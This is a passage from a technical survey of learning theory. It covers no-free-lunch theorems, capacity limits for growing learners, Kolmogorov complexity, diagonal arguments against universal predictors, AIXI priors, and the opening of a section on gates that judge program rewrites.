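An earlier version of the 2025 paper included two simulations on synthetic data, which the current version leaves out. In one, a learner raised the degree of a polynomial classifier step by step up to 30, with 150 training examples, 60 validation examples and 1,000 test examples, over five random seeds. The simulation compared the two-gate rule with a policy that accepted any increase in capacity as long as the training loss did not rise. The measure was the test error of the last accepted hypothesis.

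The settings make this a poor test of the theory. The cap was 31, which is the VC dimension of degree-30 polynomials in one variable. If the simulation counted capacity this way, the cap never rejected anything, and any difference between the policies came from the validation gate. That gate may have been too strict to be informative. With the listed constant of 0.10, the formula for ε requires a gain of about 15 percentage points plus the margin. The simulation flipped 35 per cent of labels, so even a perfect rule would beat guessing by only about 15 points.

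The other simulation kept the class fixed and varied the amount of training, with 500 training examples and 20 seeds. One policy trained for 50,000 steps, while the other stopped once its step sizes added up to 2.5, which takes 250 steps at the initial step size of 0.01. The measure was the gap between test loss and training loss. A small gap is weak evidence of good learning, because a learner that has barely trained also has a small gap.

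A theorem in the paper shows that the expected gap is at most a constant times M e^(βM)/m, where M is the sum of the step sizes and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The proof requires that replacing one training example would not change the schedule of steps, so it doesn't cover a learner that adjusts its schedule in response to its training data, as a self-modifying learner might well do.

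### Growing learners on benign problems

The boundary concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution, so a learner outside it can still do well on the particular distribution it is trained and tested on. Suppose D is spread evenly over ten points and the labels contain no noise. A learner that fits all 50 of its training examples will have an expected risk of at most about 0.5 per cent, however large its class is.

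Even with unlimited growth, a learner can have a guarantee for every distribution, if the guarantee is weaker. Structural risk minimisation, a standard method, adds a penalty for complexity to the empirical risk. The class of all polynomial rules has infinite VC dimension, but a learner using this method will come within ε of any given polynomial rule after enough examples, whatever D is. The number of examples needed depends on the rule, so no single number works for all of them. PAC learnability requires such a number, so a learner without a cap loses PAC learnability.

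Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise well despite having far more capacity than the worst-case bounds allow. They reply that an agent that keeps expanding accumulates risk that the implicit biases of training cannot reliably offset. This may be true, but their theorems don't establish it, because the theorems cover only what holds for all distributions.

The result also assumes that examples are drawn i.i.d. from D. Even with a finite VC dimension, an agent can violate this assumption by acting on its surroundings in ways that change the distribution it learns from, or by selecting examples by their labels.

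### Where computability enters

The boundary doesn't depend on the halting problem, because the proofs count examples and labellings and place no limit on computing time. They would apply even to a learner with an oracle for the halting problem, since knowing which programs halt doesn't reveal the labels of unseen points. The halting problem is relevant to checking whether an arbitrary program will keep its envelope bounded, because that depends on the program's behaviour. The capacity gate avoids this check by admitting only classes within a family fixed in advance.

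Computability does matter when a learner changes its substrate, the machine it runs on. A learner that moves between machines that can simulate each other needs the same number of examples, although its running time may change. Moving it to a machine with a fixed number of memory states can make even thresholds unlearnable.

A counting argument shows why. A deterministic learner with nine memory states can finish training in at most nine ways, so it can produce at most nine hypotheses. Suppose the points 1 to 100 are equally likely, and consider the ten thresholds 1, 11, 21, ..., 91. Any two of them disagree on at least ten points, so no hypothesis can have a risk below 5 per cent for both. For at least one threshold, all nine hypotheses therefore have a risk of 5 per cent or more, however many examples the learner sees. In practice this limit is negligible, because with 100 bits of memory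 the same argument excludes only risks below about 4 × 10⁻³¹.

The usual definition of PAC learning allows the learner to be any function from samples to hypotheses. The halting problem can matter if the learner has to be a program. Some classes with finite VC dimension cannot be learned by any program. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (*Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes*, 2024) observe that the known examples depend on an artificial numbering of programs, proofs or formulas. They prove that, under mild conditions, every natural class that is PAC learnable can be learned by a program.

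Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2019) prove another kind of limit in *Learnability can be undecidable*. Their learner sees a sample of numbers between 0 and 1, drawn from an unknown distribution over finitely many numbers, and has to name a finite set that contains most of the probability. Some learner can do this reliably exactly when only finitely many sizes of infinity lie between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can neither prove nor refute that condition. "Undecidable" here means independent of the axioms, a different sense from the one used for the halting problem. The task also differs from the classification problems above, which are still learnable exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

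## Infinitely many problems and non-uniform averages

Neither kind of undecidability affects the no-free-lunch theorem when X and Y are finite. Any function on a finite set can be written as a lookup table, and a program that contains the table can compute the function. In the three-point case there are twelve deterministic algorithms and eight functions, so a program could confirm the equality by running every algorithm on every function, which takes 96 runs.

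A table of a function's values quickly becomes too large to write down. Streeter considers a genetic algorithm that searches over 500-byte candidates, each with a four-byte objective value. The table would need 2^4005 bits, while the program that evaluates candidates in practice might occupy tens of megabytes. Real objectives therefore have unusually short programs. If the domain is infinite, no finite table can list a function's values, and some functions have no program.

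### No default average

A set is countably infinite if one can list its members as first, second, third and so on without end. No probability distribution gives every member of such a set the same probability, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Equal positive probabilities would have an infinite sum, and zero probabilities would sum to zero.

The equality can still hold for some non-uniform distributions. Streeter proves that Igel and Toussaint's condition, that rearranging a function's values never changes its probability, is also sufficient for infinitely many functions, each with its own finite domain. For example, if we choose a domain size n with probability 1/2^n and then choose uniformly among the 2^n yes-or-no functions on n points, all algorithms tie. One can defend a uniform average over finitely many functions as making no assumptions, but Streeter points out that this defence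 is not available in the infinite case. Anyone who claims that the equality applies to infinitely many functions has to argue that real problems have the required symmetry.

When the domain is infinite, coin tosses can replace the uniform average. Suppose a separate fair toss decides the value, 0 or 1, at each whole number. Every new query then returns a fresh toss, so all algorithms tie after any finite number of queries. This is consistent with *Continuous lunches are free!* (Auger and Teytaud, 2007), which proves that the natural extension of the theorem to countably infinite domains fails, but that some non-trivial distributions still make all search methods perform equally.

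The coin-toss average gives zero total weight to the objectives that a computer could calculate. There are only countably many programs, so there are countably many computable functions. Each has probability zero, because infinitely many tosses would have to match it, and countably many zeros add up to zero. Two algorithms could therefore perform differently on every computable objective and still have the same average performance.

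### Matching functions on the whole numbers

One part of the finite theorem needs no probabilities. *Computable and incomputable functions and search algorithms* (Woodward, 2009) considers functions from the whole numbers to the whole numbers. Its main result is that, given two search algorithms and a function, computable or not, one can construct a new function on which the two perform identically. The natural reading is that the second algorithm does on the new function exactly what the first does on the old one. *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (Rowe, Vose and Wright, 2009) proves a theorem of this form for domains of any size. On the whole numbers, its construction works as follows.

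1. Run algorithm A on the given function f and record the values it sees, v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on.
2. Run algorithm B with no function in place. Answer its first query with v₁, its second with v₂, and so on.
3. Let f′ be the function that these answers define. At any point B never queries, f′ can take any value.

B then gets the same values from f′, in the same order, as A gets from f. For example, if f(x) = x² and A queries 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order, it gets 0, 1, 4 and 9. If B queries 1, 0, 3 and 2 in order, it gets the same values from a function f′ with f′(1) = 0, f′(0) = 1, f′(3) = 4 and f′(2) = 9.

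This result establishes that a matching function exists, but not how likely it is. In the finite theorem, the same construction pairs all the functions one to one, so giving them equal weights makes the averages equal. No such equal weighting exists on the whole numbers. If f is a common problem and f′ never arises, A is the better algorithm in practice, even though the matching result still holds.

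Woodward also shows that the Kolmogorov complexities of the functions and the algorithms, meaning the lengths of their shortest programs, are related. For example, if B eventually queries every point, a program can compute f′(x) by simulating both algorithms until B queries x. The shortest program for f′ is therefore at most slightly longer than the programs for A, B and f combined.

If B leaves some points out, the simulation may run forever, and the matching function may have to be incomputable. Suppose A's queries return 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. B can simulate all programs in parallel while it queries odd numbers. Whenever the i-th program halts on input 2i, B queries 2i at a moment when the next answer will differ from that program's output. Every program then disagrees with f′ somewhere or fails to halt, so none computes f′, although A, B and f are all computable. Matching within the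 computable functions can therefore fail over an infinite run, but it never fails for a fixed finite number of queries, since f′ can then be 0 at every point B has not queried.

### The dispute over continuous domains

Many practical objectives depend on real numbers, such as a temperature or the angle of a wing. Auger and Teytaud model the objective as a random function on a continuous domain and conclude that the no-free-lunch theorem does not hold there.

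Rowe and colleagues accept that this conclusion holds for the probabilistic theorem, but argue that it reveals a failure of the probabilistic framework more than an absence of the underlying symmetry. They restate the theorem without probabilities, requiring that an algorithm's performance on a set of functions depend only on the collection of value sequences it produces there. All "efficient" algorithms then perform equally well if and only if the set is closed under permutation. On the whole numbers, an algorithm is efficient if it reaches every point after finitely many queries, which excludes one that queries all the odd numbers before any even ones. They also prove that when the performance measure depends on a fixed finite number of queries, all algorithms perform equally well on a closed set, efficient or not. Their algorithms need not be computable, so the result also covers computable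 ones.

The restatement is correct, but it doesn't replace an average, because comparing infinite collections by size doesn't measure how often a method works. For the yes-or-no functions on the whole numbers, any algorithm finds a 1 within ten queries on as many functions as it fails on, since both collections are infinite and have the same size. If fair coin tosses determine the function's values, however, the algorithm succeeds with probability 1,023/1,024.

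*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum*, which Alabert, Berti and colleagues (2015) later published in revised form, settles most of the probabilistic question. It gives two random functions on the interval from 0 to 1 for which all algorithms perform equally well. One takes independent, identically distributed random values at every point. The other is a constant function of random height. Neither is of practical interest. If the independent values follow a bell curve, for example, almost every such function is unbounded, so there is no minimum to find.

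Auger and Teytaud's assumptions exclude both examples. Independent values violate measurability, a technical condition needed to define a function's average over part of the interval. Constant functions violate a requirement about medians, which the later paper calls somewhat artificial. That paper also reports a gap in Auger and Teytaud's proof, at a step where the randomness of the objective is mixed up with that of the algorithm, but it regards their theorem as correct.

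Its own main theorem concerns a random function on the interval that is measurable and has finite variance at every point. If all algorithms tie on every performance measure, the function is constant in the sense that its values at any two given points are equal with probability 1.

The proof compares algorithms that start differently. Two algorithms may start at different points, so every point's value must have the same distribution. They may also start with different pairs of points, so the values at every pair must have the same correlation, regardless of the distance between the points. Measurability forces the correlation between very close points towards 1, so the correlation must be 1 for every pair.

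A free lunch on some measure is thus almost unavoidable for continuous objectives. The paper leaves open whether there is one when only the lowest value found counts. It argues that the domain is at least the rational numbers, because arbitrary-precision arithmetic is now common. This is a reply to the usual defence of finite domains, that computers round real numbers. Rounding wouldn't restore the equality in any case, because a smooth function still has similar values at neighbouring points of a grid.

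### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal distribution

If equal weights are unavailable or implausible, one alternative is to weight objectives by simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f with finite X and Y is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints its table, given X and Y. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on f. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a string of a million 1s, which has a very short description, and a record of a million coin tosses, which probably needs about a million bits.

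Most functions, like the coin tosses, have no short program that computes them, because there are far fewer short programs than functions. The uniform average therefore puts nearly all its weight on functions without any pattern that a search could use.

Limiting the length of programs is enough to break the equality. Streeter considers all functions with K at most k, each equally likely, and takes one simple function h whose values are well mixed, such as the remainder on division by a fixed number. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so if h has at least 2^(k+1) distinct rearrangements, some of them must be missing from the set. The set is then not closed under permutation. For 32-byte candidates and one-byte values, this argument holds for every limit from some tens of bytes (enough to include h) up to about 9 × 10^77 bits.

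Solomonoff's universal distribution has no such cut-off. It gives each function the probability

m(f) = c · 2^(−K(f)),

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. A function whose shortest program is ten bits shorter is 1,024 times as likely. Up to a constant factor, m(f) is also the probability that a universal computer prints f when coin tosses supply its program. Woodward draws a similar connection for searches through a space of programs, where the ease of finding a function is the same thing as the space's bias towards it.

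Because of the halting problem, we cannot compute K(f) in general. We could run every program shorter than the table of f to see which ones print the table, but some will still be running when we stop, and one of them might yet print it. A general procedure for deciding which programs halt would remove this obstacle. Without one, we can keep running the programs and lower our estimate of K(f) whenever a shorter one prints the table, but in general we cannot tell when the estimate has reached its final value.

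No program can compute K for every function. If one could, then for a large enough X, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first function whose complexity exceeds the longer program's own length. That function would then have a program shorter than its shortest program, which is a contradiction.

As in the finite theorem, this places no limit on any single X and Y. The functions from X to Y have finitely many complexities, so some program contains the complete list. But no single program can produce the list for every X and Y. In their paper on optimisation under this distribution, Everitt and colleagues therefore note that the best search procedure is incomputable. Programs can only approximate the average, for instance by using a standard file compressor to estimate complexity.

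### How large the free lunch is

Streeter proved in 2003 that the equality fails under the universal distribution. Suppose a function h has complexity k, so that its probability is at least 2^(−k). At most 2^k functions can be that likely. If the equality held, every rearrangement of h would be as likely as h, which is impossible if h has more than 2^k rearrangements. For example, a yes-or-no function on 16-bit strings that answers yes for half of them has more than 2^k rearrangements if its shortest program is under about eight kilobytes. Streeter acknowledges that the proof does not show that any algorithm beats random search, or that the algorithms differ on a measure people would use.

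Lattimore and Hutter prove a similar result for learning from labelled points. They use two labels and a version of Solomonoff's distribution, and the learner sees all but k of the 2^n points. For fixed k and large n, some learner mislabels fewer than half the unseen points on average. Whenever every label it has seen is 1, this learner predicts 1 for the rest. The function that is 1 everywhere keeps a fixed share of the probability as n grows, while the share of any function whose only 0s are among the k unseen points shrinks to zero.

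They call this result "extremely weak", since the learner must already have seen almost everything. They also have a stronger result for a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its data. If it sees a small random fraction θ of n points, its error rate on the rest is at most about 2K(f)/(nθ). With ten million points, a tenth of them labelled, and a K(f) of 5,000 bits, this bound is about 1 per cent.

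The labelled points must be well spread. Lattimore and Hutter take the sixteen four-bit strings and label each with its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings, all labelled 0, will probably predict 0 for the other eight and get every one wrong. This learner is also incomputable, since finding the simplest consistent function requires computing complexities.

For search, Everitt and colleagues use needle functions, which are 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere. A needle at the first point has a short program, whose length doesn't depend on the size of the search space X. There are |X| possible needles and too few short programs for all of them, so at least one needle has complexity at least log₂|X| − 1. If the first needle's shortest program is 20 bits long, this complex needle must have a different probability from the first once X has more than 2^21 points, or about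 two million. The two functions are rearrangements of each other, so there is a free lunch for some performance measure. A longer proof gives the same conclusion for the number of queries an algorithm needs to find the maximum.

They then show that this advantage is limited. For every computable search algorithm a, there is a positive constant c_a such that the expected number of queries is at least c_a|X|. The proof uses a diagonal construction to build a bad function for each algorithm. A short program can simulate the algorithm on every function from X to Y and print one on which the algorithm finds the maximum last. The simulations all finish, because the algorithm always returns a query and the set of functions is finite. The program's length hardly grows with X, so the bad function keeps a fixed share of the probability however large X becomes, which gives the bound on the average.

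Even an algorithm that could solve the halting problem would face such a limit. If all needles are equally likely, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives every algorithm an average of (|X| + 1)/2 queries. The universal distribution gives each needle at least a fixed fraction of its uniform probability, so the expected number of queries still grows in proportion to |X|, whether or not the algorithm is computable. Needles are hard to find even though they are simple to describe. In a space of 2^20 points, specifying a needle takes about 20 bits plus a constant, while specifying a typical yes-or-no function takes about a million bits.

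Random search never needs more than |X| queries, so no method can beat it by more than a constant factor as X grows. Everitt and colleagues therefore call the free lunch small, though only in this asymptotic sense. For an algorithm with a 100-bit description, c_a may be around 2^(−100). In a space of 2^60 points, the bound would then guarantee only that the algorithm needs at least 2^(−40) of a query, which is no restriction. Some algorithms may therefore do far better than others on any space of practical size.

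### Whether the distribution assumes its conclusion

One objection to preferring simple functions is that it assumes some problems deserve more weight than others, contrary to the no-free-lunch theorem. Lattimore and Hutter concede that simplicity is a bias, but argue that it is a universal one because it favours no style of structured problem over another. Everitt and colleagues add that if an unknown computer program generated the objective, a uniform distribution over programs is more natural than one over tables.

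The objection overstates the theorem, which doesn't show that the uniform distribution is correct. But the universal distribution isn't free of assumptions either. It depends on the choice of universal computer, which can determine the result entirely for small problems. In the three-point case, one could design a computer whose shortest program prints any chosen one of the eight functions. The theorems of Everitt and colleagues therefore apply only to spaces above a size that depends on the computer.

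Researchers also disagree about which distribution should replace the uniform one. One proposal, by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, makes every frequency of 1s in a sequence of bits equally likely, instead of every sequence. For ten bits, this raises the probability of ten 1s from 1/1,024 to 1/11. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2023) argues that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict this distribution. His argument relies on evidence about the world, and any defence of the universal distribution must do the same to show that real objectives tend to be simple.

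The universality that Lattimore and Hutter appeal to also has a drawback. For any computable distribution over problems, the universal distribution gives each function at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the computable one does. It therefore gives non-negligible weight to every computable class of structured problems, but also to needle-in-a-haystack functions, on which every search method does badly. A narrower distribution that excluded these functions could offer a much larger free lunch, but choosing it would require knowing more about the problems in advance.

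## For every computable predictor, a sequence it cannot learn

Everitt and colleagues combined a diagonal construction with the universal distribution to show a limit on average performance. A diagonal construction can also show a limit on an agent's performance without any distribution over problems. The simplest case is predicting a sequence of bits.

A predictor here is a total program that takes the bits seen so far and guesses the next one. It learns an infinite sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. A sequence is computable if some program prints it bit by bit without end. Legg (2006) notes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that every computable sequence has a predictor that is never wrong. This predictor counts the bits seen so far and runs the program that prints the sequence to get the next one. But no single predictor can learn all computable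 sequences.

For any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of p's guess after seeing the earlier bits, so p guesses every bit wrong. The sequence is computable because p always halts, which means each bit takes finite time to compute.

Suppose, for example, that p guesses whichever bit has occurred more often so far, or 0 if there is a tie.

| Bits so far | Majority vote guesses | Next bit |
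|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The sequence alternates forever because it has equally many 0s and 1s after an even number of bits and one extra 1 after an odd number. A predictor that always guesses the opposite of the last bit makes at most one error on it.

Predictors that give probabilities instead of definite guesses face the same problem. At each step, we choose a bit to which p gives a probability of at most 1/2. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, measures the result by logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ q when the predictor gives the actual bit probability q. Over a thousand steps, p's total loss is at least 1,000, while a predictor that gives every actual bit a probability of 1 has no loss. A program may be unable to determine whether a probability is exactly 1/2 or slightly more, but Legg points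 out that it can estimate p's probabilities as accurately as necessary, so we can still make p's advantage over random guessing as small as we like.

### Rewrites, hangs and objectives that respond

As in the reduction to a fixed map, p stands for the whole system, including every later version of its code. To build the sequence, we run the system, rewrites included, and set each term to the opposite of the system's guess.

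Suppose the majority-vote program rewrites itself after two errors in a row, and then always predicts the opposite of the last bit. On 10101... it makes two errors, rewrites itself and makes no more errors. But its diagonal sequence is 10000..., because the new version predicts a 1 after every 0. The original majority vote would have learned that sequence after two errors.

A program cannot avoid this limit by computing its own diagonal sequence and predicting those bits. The first bit depends on the program's own first prediction, so the program has to simulate itself. That simulation has to run another simulation, and so on without end. The program never outputs a prediction, so it is not total.

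A program that hangs on some inputs also has a sequence it cannot learn. If it guesses at every step of the construction, it fails on the diagonal sequence, as before. If it hangs after some finite string of bits, it fails on every sequence that begins with that string.

We can also read the diagonal sequence as an objective that changes in response to the agent. At each step, one of the two possible guesses has value 1 and the other 0, and the agent always makes the guess with value 0. Wolpert and Macready's theorem for changing objectives does not cover this case, because the objective depends on what the agent does.

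It makes no difference to p whether the objective responds to each guess or the whole sequence is computed beforehand, but it makes a large difference to other predictors. Many of them can easily predict the fixed sequence 10101..., but an environment that sees each guess before setting the bit defeats every predictor, computable or not. If the environment sets the bit first, a predictor that then guesses by tossing a coin is right half the time on average.

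Legg extends the limit to reinforcement learners, which choose actions to obtain rewards. They have to predict which actions will lead to rewards, so limits on prediction also limit them.

### How this differs from equal averages

Bit prediction has its own no-free-lunch result. *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification* (2016) explains that every algorithm errs half the time on average over all 2^n sequences of n bits. With five bits, the majority vote makes no errors on 00000 and five on 10101. Of the other 30 sequences, 5 produce one error, 10 produce two, 10 produce three and 5 produce four. Every deterministic predictor has the same counts, for the same reason that search algorithms tie.

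The diagonal result doesn't need an average, so it also applies to the computable sequences, which have no uniform average. But it doesn't make all predictors equally good. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns exactly the sequences that are all 0s from some point on. A second predictor could follow 10101... as long as the data match it, and guess 0 after the first mismatch. It would learn every sequence the first one learns, and also 10101... We can keep adding sequences in this way, but for each improved predictor there is still a diagonal sequence it cannot learn.

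Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves that failure is far more common than success for every method, and that no method dominates all others. In the simplest case, he compares the sizes of infinite sets. If a predictor is always right after the first m bits, those bits and the predictor determine the rest of the sequence. A predictor can therefore learn only countably many sequences, while uncountably many exist. This comparison is of little use for computable sequences, because there are only countably many of them.

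### Halving a list of predictors

A program can make few errors if it has a finite list of total predictors and one of them is perfect. The halving algorithm takes a majority vote of the predictors on the list that have made no errors so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining predictors were wrong too, and the algorithm drops them. It never drops the perfect one, so with N predictors it makes at most log₂ N errors, which is ten for 1,024 predictors.

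No algorithm can guarantee fewer errors for every list. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (Hutter, 2003) considers a list with one predictor for each possible string of n bits. An adversary can make each bit the opposite of the algorithm's guess, so the algorithm makes n errors while one predictor on the list makes none. For example, every algorithm makes three errors on one of the eight possible strings of three bits.

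If every predictor on its list is total, the halving algorithm is also a total program, so it has a diagonal sequence. No predictor on the list is perfect on that sequence, because if one were, the algorithm would make only finitely many errors. This finite bound on errors can fail when the data respond to the algorithm. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) considers people who change their features to get a better label, and shows that the standard halving algorithm may then make infinitely many errors even if one rule on its list is perfect.

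The same idea works for an infinite list, provided a program can produce the list and every predictor on it is total. The simplest method is to follow the earliest predictor on the list that has made no errors. If the i-th predictor is perfect, this method makes at most i − 1 errors. Barzdiņš and Freivald (1972) studied such prediction in *On the prediction of general recursive functions*. Podnieks (1977), in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies*, credits them with a strategy that makes at most log₂ n errors on the n-th function in a list, or 19 on the millionth. Podnieks also proves that such strategies can need time of order 2^(2^(cm)) for the m-th prediction, where c is a constant.

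No program can list all total predictors. If one could, a learner could predict each bit using the first predictor on the list that had made no errors so far, and it would learn every computable sequence. Such a predictor would always exist, because every finite string of bits is the start of some computable sequence, so the learner would itself be a total program. But its diagonal sequence would then be computable, and the learner would fail on that sequence, which is a contradiction.

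A program can easily list all programs in order of length, but some of them run forever. A predictor that tries them in order may wait forever for one of these to produce a guess. If it skips programs that take too long, it may skip the only one that predicts the sequence correctly.

An oracle for the halting problem would remove this obstacle. The method only has to check whether a program halts on the current string of bits and on the shorter strings before it, and the oracle can settle that finite number of cases. The method can then skip any program that fails to halt on one of them, and so learn every computable sequence. It does not have to check whether a program is total, which even the oracle cannot decide in general because totality depends on infinitely many inputs.

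The resulting predictor isn't computable, and neither is its diagonal sequence. This avoids the contradiction, because one arises only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function, as Ord and Kieu explain in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*. The predictor still fails on a sequence that a program with the same oracle can print. Sterkenburg notes that the same argument applies to predictors with stronger oracles.

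### Putnam's argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam treated such a definition as a design for a learning machine, and argued that no "cleverest possible" learning machine can exist. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) presents the argument as a conflict between two conditions.

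1. If the data follow a computable pattern, the machine must eventually give the next bit of the pattern a probability above 1/2, and continue to do so.
2. The machine must be computable.

Putnam's own version of the second condition is weaker, requiring only that, for any true computable pattern, one can compute a number of further observations after which the machine's probability will exceed 1/2. His sequence therefore continues with 0s until the machine gives another 0 a probability above 1/2, then has a 1, and repeats this process forever, rather than reversing every guess. The machine may be right much of the time, but infinitely often it gives a probability above 1/2 to a 0 when the next term is 1.

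Carnap replied that a machine need only learn laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of the observations just before it. He said no physicist would seriously consider Putnam's example of a law that makes the prime-numbered positions red. This restriction avoids the diagonal argument for deterministic laws, because a program can list all such laws. Putnam thought the restriction too narrow, since existing scientific methods could discover the prime-number pattern.

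Putnam also claimed that another method meets both conditions. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and the method uses the earliest one that agrees with all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the method will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg, building on earlier work by Kelly and colleagues, replies that this method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program can produce a supply that includes every computable pattern. If the supply is part of the method, the method violates one of the two conditions, just as Carnap's does.

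Sterkenburg's reply seems right, and it also applies to programs that rewrite themselves on advice from outside. If the source of the advice is computable, the diagonal argument covers the program and the source together. It is an open question whether human invention is computable, and Sterkenburg asks how anyone would find out.

Solomonoff's universal distribution can learn every computable sequence, but it is not itself computable. Programs can approximate its predictions, but anyone using them has to decide when to stop improving the approximation. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, which has a diagonal sequence it cannot learn. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists.

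### How complex a general predictor must be

A predictor could instead aim to learn only the sequences whose shortest program has at most n bits. Legg proves that any predictor that does this must itself have a complexity of at least n bits, up to a constant. For any predictor p, the diagonal sequence, in which each bit is the opposite of p's guess, can be generated by a program consisting of p and a few instructions that reverse its guesses. If p is much shorter than n bits, this program has at most n bits, so p fails to learn a sequence it was supposed to learn.

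A predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn every endless sequence printed by a program of at most n bits. There are 2^(n+1) − 1 such programs, of which some number h print endless sequences. Legg's predictor has h built in. To guess the next bit, it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed enough bits to include it, then follows one that agrees with the data so far. The other programs eventually stop printing, so in the end only the h endless ones remain, and the predictor can learn any of their sequences.

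The number h therefore gives the predictor all the information it needs about which programs continue forever, and h takes only about n bits to write down. But no program can compute h for every n. If one could, a predictor would only need to contain that program and the number n, which takes about 20 bits to write when n is a million. The predictor would then be far shorter than a predictor must be to learn every sequence of complexity up to n.

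A complex sequence can be easy to predict. A million random bits followed by 0s forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it. Legg proves that for any n, there are sequences that no predictor shorter than n bits learns, even though programs only slightly longer than n bits generate them.

These hard sequences are also extremely slow to compute. One short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the n-th bit within 2^n steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first one that matches the data. This predictor learns the diagonal sequence of any reasonably fast predictor, though at n = 30 it may already need about 4.6 × 10^18 steps. Predictors therefore need to be complex only to learn sequences that nobody could compute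 in practice. A predictor with limited computing time still has a diagonal sequence that takes hardly longer to compute than its own guesses.

Legg also proves that every sufficiently rich formal system has a number m such that, for every n larger than m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n.

1. Suppose the system could prove this of some predictor. A search program could then go through all proofs in order until it found one, and print the predictor.
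2. The search program consists of a fixed part and the number n, so its length is a constant plus about log₂ n bits.
3. The predictor it prints therefore has a complexity of at most about that length.
4. But a predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n bits or more. For large n, this is a contradiction.

Legg assumes only that the system is consistent, but the last step also requires that the statement the system proves is true. He estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and computer. The predictors exist for every n, and someone might write one by luck, but nobody could use the system to prove that it works.

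### Universal agents and bad priors

The diagonal argument leaves open whether an incomputable agent could be optimal. The best-known candidate is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment. Hutter and others proved that it is optimal in several senses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that these results either depend on the choice of universal computer or hold for every policy.

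For pure prediction, the choice of computer matters less because it changes the bound on the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence by at most a constant. An agent's actions, however, affect what it observes, so a bad prior can keep the agent from ever getting the evidence that would correct that prior.

Leike and Hutter construct such a prior for any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. They add an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent is about 99 per cent confident that it is in this environment. The expected value of deviating is then less than 0.01, so the agent keeps pressing left as long as it expects more than that from doing so. While it follows the policy, it observes exactly what it would in a normal environment,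 so its confidence never falls.

This result also affects the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, an agent's expected reward over all computable environments under a universal prior. With a suitable choice of prior, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and an AIXI agent built on a different prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. Wherever two policies act differently, some environment rewards one and punishes the other. Pareto optimality is therefore no evidence that AIXI is a good agent. Policies can still have very different expected rewards under a given prior.

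All policies are equally good under another of Leike and Hutter's priors. The agent lives for m steps and chooses between two actions at each step. Leike and Hutter design a universal computer that reads a string of m bits before running each program, and swaps the two actions at each step where the string has a 1. All strings are equally likely, so the agent's actions don't affect its expected reward. The prior has a symmetry like the one behind the no-free-lunch theorem, with swapped actions in place of relabelled points. They call this computer unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits. The proof also fails if the agent lives longer while the computer stays the same.

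## Deciding whether a rewrite is an improvement

The diagonal constructions so far defeat a predictor by choosing its data. A similar construction defeats programs that evaluate other programs. Many designs for self-improvement depend on such an evaluator. One part of the system proposes a rewrite, and another, such as a test suite or an automated reviewer, decides whether to install it. Moser and colleagues ask what such an evaluator can guarantee.

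### Scores and gates

In this model, an agent is a program together with any data stored with it. A true score J gives each program a value, and a rewrite q is an improvement on the current program p if J(q) > J(p). The score depends only on what a program computes, so a rewrite that only makes a program faster is never an improvement. J may be impossible to compute. In the main example, J(p) is 1 if p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

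A gate is a procedure that takes p and q, always halts, and either accepts or rejects the rewrite. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Achieving both properties is difficult, but achieving just one is easy, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

### The recursion theorem

The proof needs a program that can refer to its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, guarantees that such programs exist. For any total program f that turns one program text into another, there is a program e that computes the same thing as f(e). *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a quine, a program that prints its own text. If f(x) is a program that prints the text x, then f(e) prints the text of e, and so does e.

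The proof is short.

1. For any program x, let d(x) be a program that runs x on x's own text, treats the output as a new program, and runs that program on whatever input d(x) received. Writing d(x) only involves editing text, so it doesn't matter whether x halts.
2. Let v be the program that turns any x into f(d(x)).
3. Let e be d(v). When e runs, it first runs v on v's own text, which gives f(d(v)). This is f(e), and e then runs it.

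### No gate is both sound and complete

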